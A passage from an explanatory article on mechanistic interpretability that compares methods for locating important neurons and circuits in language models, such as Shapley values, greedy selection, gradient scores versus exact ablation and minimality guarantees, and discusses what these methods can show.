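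Random groups suit large sets of prompts because each test can use a different prompt pair. The same tests then average over both prompts and groups, whereas Blocks and Hierarchical repeat their measurements on every pair.

The same averages can show how much another method might have missed. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 hidden units or attention components that attribution patching ranked highest, and calculated an upper bound on the effect of each of the others. If a neuron's two averages differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, the 99% upper bound on its effect is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.09. The largest bound among the remaining neurons applies to the whole set.

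This doesn't require a stricter error probability for each neuron. If some overlooked neuron has an effect above the overall bound, the bound for that neuron must have failed, and the chance of that is at most 1%. The calculation assumes that the estimates are roughly unbiased and normally distributed, so strong interactions could make the bound too low.

In one test on a single prompt pair, the bound revealed the largest missed component fairly early. With many prompts, calculating the bound took much less computation than individually patching 1,024 components on every pair. It is therefore useful alongside attribution patching, which can't show when it is safe to stop checking.

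### Shapley values

The methods above estimate what a neuron does alone, so they undervalue redundant neurons. Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead average a neuron's added effect over many combinations of the other neurons. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied them to neurons in image-recognition networks in 2020.

To calculate Shapley values, the researcher replaces the neurons one at a time in a random order and records how much each replacement changes the output. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. For example, two redundant neurons might flip 2 prompts each when replaced alone and 60 when replaced together. Each neuron then adds 2 flips if it is replaced first and 58 if it is replaced second, so its Shapley value is 30.

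The table applies this to the five patterns of interaction described earlier, again with 100 prompts.

| Pattern | Flips alone | Flips together | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 40 and 40 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| Dominance | 90 and 5 | 91 | 88 and 3 |
| Cancellation | 40 and 0 | 0 | 20 and −20 |
| Vanishing effect | 40 and 40 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Redundancy | 2 and 2 | 60 | 30 and 30 |

Shapley values reveal the redundant pair and show that one neuron in the cancelling pair counteracts the other. But they are zero for two neurons that each flip 40 prompts when replaced alone, if replacing the second undoes the effect of replacing the first. They also shrink as the number of backups grows. If the joint effect of 60 appeared only after replacing ten equivalent neurons, each would have a value of 6, well below a threshold of 20.

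Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the neurons involved. When only pairs interact, a neuron's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the sum of its interactions, which is what random groups would give at p = 50%. A small p is better for finding neurons that matter alone, while a large p gives more weight to neurons that matter in combination.

This method needs many more tests than a group search. One random order of 43,008 output coordinates takes 43,008 tests, as many as a full sweep, and a reliable average needs many orders. The researcher can stop each order once the model no longer gives any correct answers, but the method is more practical for a shortlist. With twelve neurons, the researcher can measure all 4,096 subsets, as Yavuz did, and calculate the values exactly from the results.

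Another method estimates the interactions themselves. A researcher could measure random groups and fit a formula with one term for each neuron and one for each pair, with a penalty for each term used. This can work with far fewer tests than terms if most interactions are close to zero. But 43,008 candidates form about 925 million pairs, whereas 100 form only 4,950, so here too it makes sense to start from a shortlist. However, a shortlist based on single-neuron effects may already have excluded the backups.

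### Greedy selection and learned masks

Greedy selection builds a set one component at a time. At each step, it keeps the already chosen components ablated and adds the remaining component whose ablation does the most further damage. Once a component is in the set, the method can therefore find a backup for it.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested attention heads jointly in five models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. It compared the resulting set with 20 heads chosen by testing heads one at a time. In every model the two sets shared only three to five heads, yet ablating either set did about as much damage. Two methods can therefore both find important sets that have few components in common. The difference isn't due only to joint testing, because the two sets were also chosen using different criteria.

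The greedy search considered only the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated alone, so a perfect backup would never have been a candidate. Considering every component would remove that restriction but require many more tests for neurons. Choosing ten heads from 30 takes at most 255 tests, while choosing ten coordinates from 43,008 takes about 430,000. Even with every component included, the search could miss two neurons that back each other up perfectly, because ablating either without the other has no effect.

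A learned mask adjusts all the neurons together. The researcher gives each neuron a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its normal signal remains, then uses gradient descent to preserve the behaviour with as few active neurons as possible. Searching instead for the fewest replacements that break the behaviour finds different neurons. If two neurons are redundant, keeping either one preserves the behaviour, so breaking it requires replacing both. Training from different starting points can produce different masks, so the researcher should repeat it and test the final set with exact interventions.

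Measuring a neuron's activity alone is a poor substitute for any of these interventions. Kadir and colleagues ranked the individual outputs of the selected heads by the damage from ablating them and by how well their activity distinguished prompts that required network information. The same output ranked first by both measures in only one of the five models.

### When gradient scores and ablation disagree

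For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues found a marked disagreement between the 50 output coordinates with the highest gradient scores and the 50 strongest that contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA) found by exact ablation.

| Layers | Top 50 by gradient score | Top 50 by exact ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 42 |
| 27, the last layer | 37 | at most 4 |

At most eight coordinates can be on both lists. The second list contains only neurons that CHA found, but it is probably close to what a full sweep would give, because in the sweep on correct sums, CHA found all 48 coordinates with flip rates of at least 50%.

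Sovrano and colleagues suggest that gradient scores favour components close to the output, whereas exact ablation identifies the components the model depends on. This fits how gradient scores work. They are linear predictions of a change's effect, and a change in layer 4 passes through more than 20 later layers, each of which can make the prediction less accurate.

Another possible reason is that the gradient scores compare paired prompts, whereas the ablation replaces values with averages. If the layer 4 coordinate whose ablation breaks nearly every sum has a similar value in both prompts of a pair, its gradient score will be close to zero.

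One could distinguish these explanations by recalculating the gradient scores on the same prompts with the averages as the patched values, which would take only a few passes per prompt. If the coordinates in layers 3 and 4 then rose to the top, the choice of comparison caused their low ranking, but if they stayed near the bottom, the linear estimate was failing.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 comparison, in which the estimates and exact tests used the same replacement values. But it shows that a high rank on one measure is weak evidence of a high rank on another.

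Sovrano and colleagues compared CHA's results with those of full sweeps, but they didn't test how efficiently other methods would find the same neurons. Their existing data would allow a comparison with gradient scores. On correct sums in Qwen2-7B, CHA found 120 of the 160 strong coordinates with about 1,960 tests. One could take the 1,960 coordinates with the highest gradient scores and count how many of the 160 they include. A random selection of 1,960 coordinates would include about three.

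### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on the output measure and on whether the researcher wants single neurons or combinations.

| Goal | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Neurons that change a smooth score, such as a logit difference | Attribution patching, then exact tests of the highest-ranked neurons |
| Average effects over many prompts, when gradients are unreliable | Random groups |
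| Single neurons whose ablation breaks a generated answer | CHA |
| Single neurons whose ablation corrects a wrong answer | A full sweep, or a search that starts with small groups |
| Neurons that back each other up | Greedy selection or Shapley values on a broad shortlist |
| A small set that preserves a behaviour | RelP or a learned mask |

Attribution patching takes little enough compute to try first in most cases. It can't use a flip rate directly, because a yes-or-no score has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but a researcher can rank neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference and then count flips when testing them. This works less well for long answers, where no single pair of tokens represents success and failure.

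CHA makes more sense when success depends on the whole answer, or when the gradient ranking fails a check. One check is to sweep a single early layer, since that is where the gradient scores missed so much in Qwen2-7B. The sweep takes 3,584 tests there, about 3.6% of a full sweep. If the strong neurons in that layer also have high gradient scores, testing neurons in score order probably takes less compute than CHA. If they don't, the researcher can use the same sweep to check whether groups containing strong neurons stay above CHA's threshold.

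## What do the neurons found show about where a behaviour is implemented?

If ablating a neuron breaks a behaviour, the model depends on that neuron for those prompts, but the neuron may not carry out the behaviour. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, even though the cable doesn't affect which notes play. A list of neurons with large ablation effects is therefore not enough to show where a behaviour is implemented.

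### What coverage measures

Across three models and two tasks, Sovrano and colleagues report that their listed coordinates account for 97.6% to 100% of correct sums and successful jailbreaks. In the abstract they describe this as the result of ablating the listed neurons, which sounds as if they ablated the whole list at once. The measure they define is different:

coverage = (prompts that at least one listed neuron flips when ablated alone) / (eligible prompts)

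Ablating the whole list together could flip more prompts than this, if some of the neurons are redundant, or fewer, if their effects cancel.

The difference matters most when ablation corrects a wrong answer. In Qwen2-7B, coverage of arithmetic errors was 72.8%, which means that for that share of the errors, ablating a single coordinate produced the right answer. Ablating all the listed coordinates together would probably correct very few errors, because the list includes one that the model can hardly do sums without. To correct 72.8% of the errors, a researcher would have to know which coordinate to ablate for each sum.

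Some of these corrections may also be lucky. Coverage of errors rose with the models' accuracy, from 11.7% in GPT-J to 48.6% in Qwen2-1.5B and 72.8% in Qwen2-7B. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that better models leave more near misses, which are easier to correct. If many different disturbances could correct a near miss, correcting it by disturbing one coordinate is weak evidence that the coordinate caused the error.

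Coverage near 100% doesn't show that the list is complete or that every neuron on it matters. One layer 4 coordinate in Qwen2-7B flips nearly all the correct sums by itself, so coverage would be close to 100% even if the other 134 listed coordinates did nothing. A list can also reach high coverage without such a coordinate. If 40 neurons each flipped an independent 11% of the prompts, their coverage would be 1 − 0.89⁴⁰, or about 99%. Measuring the coverage of equally long lists of random coordinates would make the figures easier to interpret.

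### Comparing tasks

The arithmetic list for Qwen2-7B has 135 coordinates and the jailbreak list has 120, with only nine in common. Sovrano and colleagues express this as a Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number of different neurons on the two lists:

9 / (135 + 120 − 9) = 0.037

They conclude that most of the neurons are specific to one task. But the two lists share nine coordinates, far more than the roughly 0.16 that random lists of the same lengths would share on average. Part of the excess could arise because strong coordinates cluster in a few layers.

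Comparing the coordinates found for arithmetic and for jailbreaks helps to rule out general damage. An ablation that turned the model's output into gibberish would break sums and stop jailbreaks, so its coordinate should be on both lists. The exhaustive sweeps found 48 coordinates that each broke at least half of the correct sums on one slice, but only 10 that each stopped at least half of the jailbreaks. So at least 38 of the 48 stopped fewer than half of the jailbreaks.

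Even so, those 38 neurons may not be specific to arithmetic. A single wrong digit makes a sum incorrect, whereas a harmful answer can still be harmful after many small changes in wording. A fairer control would be another task that one small error makes incorrect, such as copying a three-digit number from the prompt.

Results on HANS, the sentence-comparison task, show that a behaviour's location also depends on when the researcher intervenes. The search found reliable neurons only when the ablation also applied while the model read the prompt. With this wider ablation, coverage of correct answers was 100% in Qwen2-7B and 99.7% in Qwen2-1.5B.

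The role of these neurons is less clear. Guessing between the two HANS labels would give about 50% accuracy on the balanced test set, but Qwen2-7B scored 61.5%, Qwen2-1.5B 32.3% and GPT-J 0%. The two scores below 50% suggest that those models often failed to write a valid label. Some of the neurons may therefore affect how a model writes its answer rather than how it compares the sentences.

### Necessary neurons and sufficient circuits

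Sovrano and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "necessity under ablation, not sufficiency, uniqueness, or minimality". A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much these properties can differ.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. It combines the components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

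| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output is always x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

Removing any one of the first five components changes the output on two of the four possible inputs. A sweep would therefore list five strong components, each with a flip rate of 50%. Yet v₁ alone always gives the right output, so the other four are necessary only because of each other. (A search that halved the network would also miss v₄ and v₅, because removing v₄, v₅ and v₆ together changes nothing.)

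The sufficient set isn't unique either. Keeping only v₂ and v₄, a pair with no component in common with v₁, also works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 reproduce the output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes such multiple explanations of one behaviour as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Yavuz found a similar case in real models, where separate subsets of hidden units can each flip an answer.

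Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality for a sufficient set:

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove alone | All six |
| Locally minimal | Every component is impossible to remove alone | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller set within it is sufficient | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set anywhere in the network is sufficient | v₁ |

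(Their own example of a quasi-minimal set is v₁ to v₅, but that set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. Including v₆ separates the two grades.)

Removing components one at a time can miss a smaller set that works. In the set v₁, v₂, v₃, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the output, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports a related problem with the criteria that researchers had used for GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit. A circuit can meet the criteria for being faithful, complete and minimal even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

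A list of strong neurons would be much more informative if sufficiency were monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set never breaks it. This is the earlier monotonicity condition, applied to the neurons the researcher keeps rather than ablates. Every sufficient set for a prompt would then have to contain each neuron whose ablation alone breaks the answer. If a sufficient set lacked such a neuron n, adding every other neuron to the set would preserve the right answer, but the result would be the same as ablating n alone, which breaks it. The number of such neurons would therefore be a lower limit on the size of any circuit for that prompt.

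The XOR network and the attention heads of GPT-2 small both violate monotonicity, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds under a much stricter test of sufficiency. The circuit must match the full network for every input in a continuous range, whatever values the removed components take within a permitted range. That permitted range must include the values produced by the original inputs, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of permitted values. Keeping an extra component then only restricts it to values the test already allowed, so the circuit still passes. This test requires formal verification, which they carried out on vision networks with 8 to 72 components, far smaller than a language model.

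### Finding a sufficient set in a few tests

Without monotonicity, a researcher can still find a quasi-minimal set very quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) do this by putting the components in a fixed order and removing more and more of them from the front.

The behaviour survives when no components are removed and breaks when all of them are. The algorithm starts by removing the first half of an ordered list of components. If the behaviour survives, the algorithm continues searching in the second half of the list, and otherwise in the first. It stops when removing the first m components preserves the behaviour but removing the first m + 1 breaks it. The components after the first m are then sufficient for the behaviour, and component m + 1 can't be removed from that set without breaking it.

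This takes at most 16 tests for 43,008 coordinates. The algorithm doesn't require monotonicity, because any sequence that starts with "works" and ends with "fails" must change somewhere. There may be many changes, and the algorithm finds only one.

The XOR network shows how little this guarantees:

| Order of removal | First test | Second test | Set returned | Component it can't lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
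| v₁ to v₆ | Remove v₁, v₂, v₃: fails | Remove v₁: fails | All six | v₁ |
| v₆ to v₁ | Remove v₆, v₅, v₄: works | Remove v₃ as well: fails | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₃ |

With the first order, the algorithm returns the whole network, although one component would be enough. With the second, it returns three components and identifies v₃ as essential, although v₁ works without it. In a language model, a crucial neuron could come near the front of the order, and the algorithm would then return almost every neuron. Placing the neurons with the lowest gradient scores first should help, but the guarantee stays the same.

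More tests give a stronger guarantee of minimality. Hadad and colleagues show that trying to remove each component in turn, and repeating this until no more can be removed, produces a locally minimal set. For N components, this can take on the order of N² tests, up to about 925 million for 43,008 coordinates. If sufficiency is monotone, a single pass of N tests is enough to find a subset-minimal set.

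Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. The method Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023 removes one component at a time, so it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing but still contain many unnecessary parts.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an MLP has a sufficient set of at most a given size for a single input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

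The proof builds a network that represents the puzzle of whether a group of people includes four who all know each other. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances, plus an input and an output. A pair's neuron becomes active only if the neurons for both people remain, and the output needs six active pairs. A sufficient set of 12 neurons (four people, six pairs, the input and the output) then exists only if four people all know each other. An efficient way to find the smallest circuit would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, and no efficient method for solving the puzzle is known.

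Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network has few layers or the desired circuit is small. Given standard assumptions in complexity theory, efficient approximation isn't possible either, under any of the five definitions considered. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose joint ablation changes the output is also NP-complete for a single input. Finding a small sufficient set is harder still if the circuit must work on every possible input.

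These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy might make a circuit easier to find, but it would also mean that more circuits could each explain the behaviour. The results also don't apply to the narrower problem that contrastive hierarchical ablation is meant to solve, which is finding every individually strong neuron. That can take a lot of computation, but it is straightforward and needs at most one test per neuron.

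### Neurons or directions

All these definitions require the researcher to choose the components first. For a language model, the options include MLP-output coordinates, hidden MLP units and learned directions (patterns of activity across many neurons).

The case for studying directions instead of single neurons is that a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each have the value 1 when an operand is even, and later layers use their total. Ablating one neuron only lowers the total from 100 to 99, so a sweep that ablates neurons one at a time finds nothing. Subtracting the whole pattern removes the information. Each neuron may also take part in many other patterns, so ablating it disturbs those too.

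Researchers often look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to approximate a model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The approximation has some error, and training these networks takes extra computation.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should try hidden units first. On subject-verb agreement, their circuits of hidden units were as small and accurate as circuits of autoencoder features from the MLP outputs, once they used the RelP scoring method. They think neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had used output coordinates, which need much larger circuits.

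RelP selected 257 hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the task of naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of these, 23 were picked by hand and sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single unit in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

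These results show that some hidden units have a specific and understandable role. However, the researchers chose the 23 units partly because their descriptions made sense. They also chose a scaling factor for each group, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The choice of unit is a particular concern for contrastive hierarchical ablation because the method searches output coordinates rather than hidden units. One could test whether these coordinates are meaningful by rotating a layer's output, so that each new coordinate is a random mixture of the old ones, and repeating the search. The original coordinates would be meaningful units if the strong effects largely disappeared after rotation, but would have no special status if the search found just as many strong "neurons" as before.

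### Checks on a claim of location

Giving a neuron its value from a matched prompt can show whether it carries the relevant information. Suppose a model correctly answers "37 + 48 =" with 85. If giving a neuron its value from "37 + 45 =" changes the answer to 82, the neuron carries information about the second number or the result. A wrong answer after giving the neuron an average value is not evidence of this. Yavuz's units for capital cities would fail this check, because they mattered when set to zero but not when given values from similar questions.

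**Restoration tests** show whether the listed neurons are enough. For the version that keeps only those neurons intact, Arora and colleagues measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (score with only the list intact − score with everything ablated) / (normal score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the right answer's margin is normally 3, falls to −1 with everything ablated, and is 2 with only the listed neurons intact. Faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%. A list of individually strong neurons could easily score much lower, because it leaves out neurons that matter only in combination.

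**Joint ablation** is the reverse test. The researcher ablates the whole list, leaves everything else intact and applies the same formula, which should now give a value near zero. Random lists of the same length from the same layers provide a comparison. In Qwen2-7B, it would be important to repeat the test without the dominant layer 4 coordinate.

Testing on **new prompts** shows whether the result depends on the examples used to find it. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four small vision networks by comparing each circuit with the full network on a few images. When they allowed slight changes to those images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the network, were certain to stay within the permitted error.

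A researcher should also repeat the search itself on different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on seven versions of a task that differ in complexity. A circuit from one version scored between 0.91 and 1.09 on all seven, while a circuit from another scored between 0.00 and 0.06. The scores depended much more on the version used to find the circuit than on the version used to test it.
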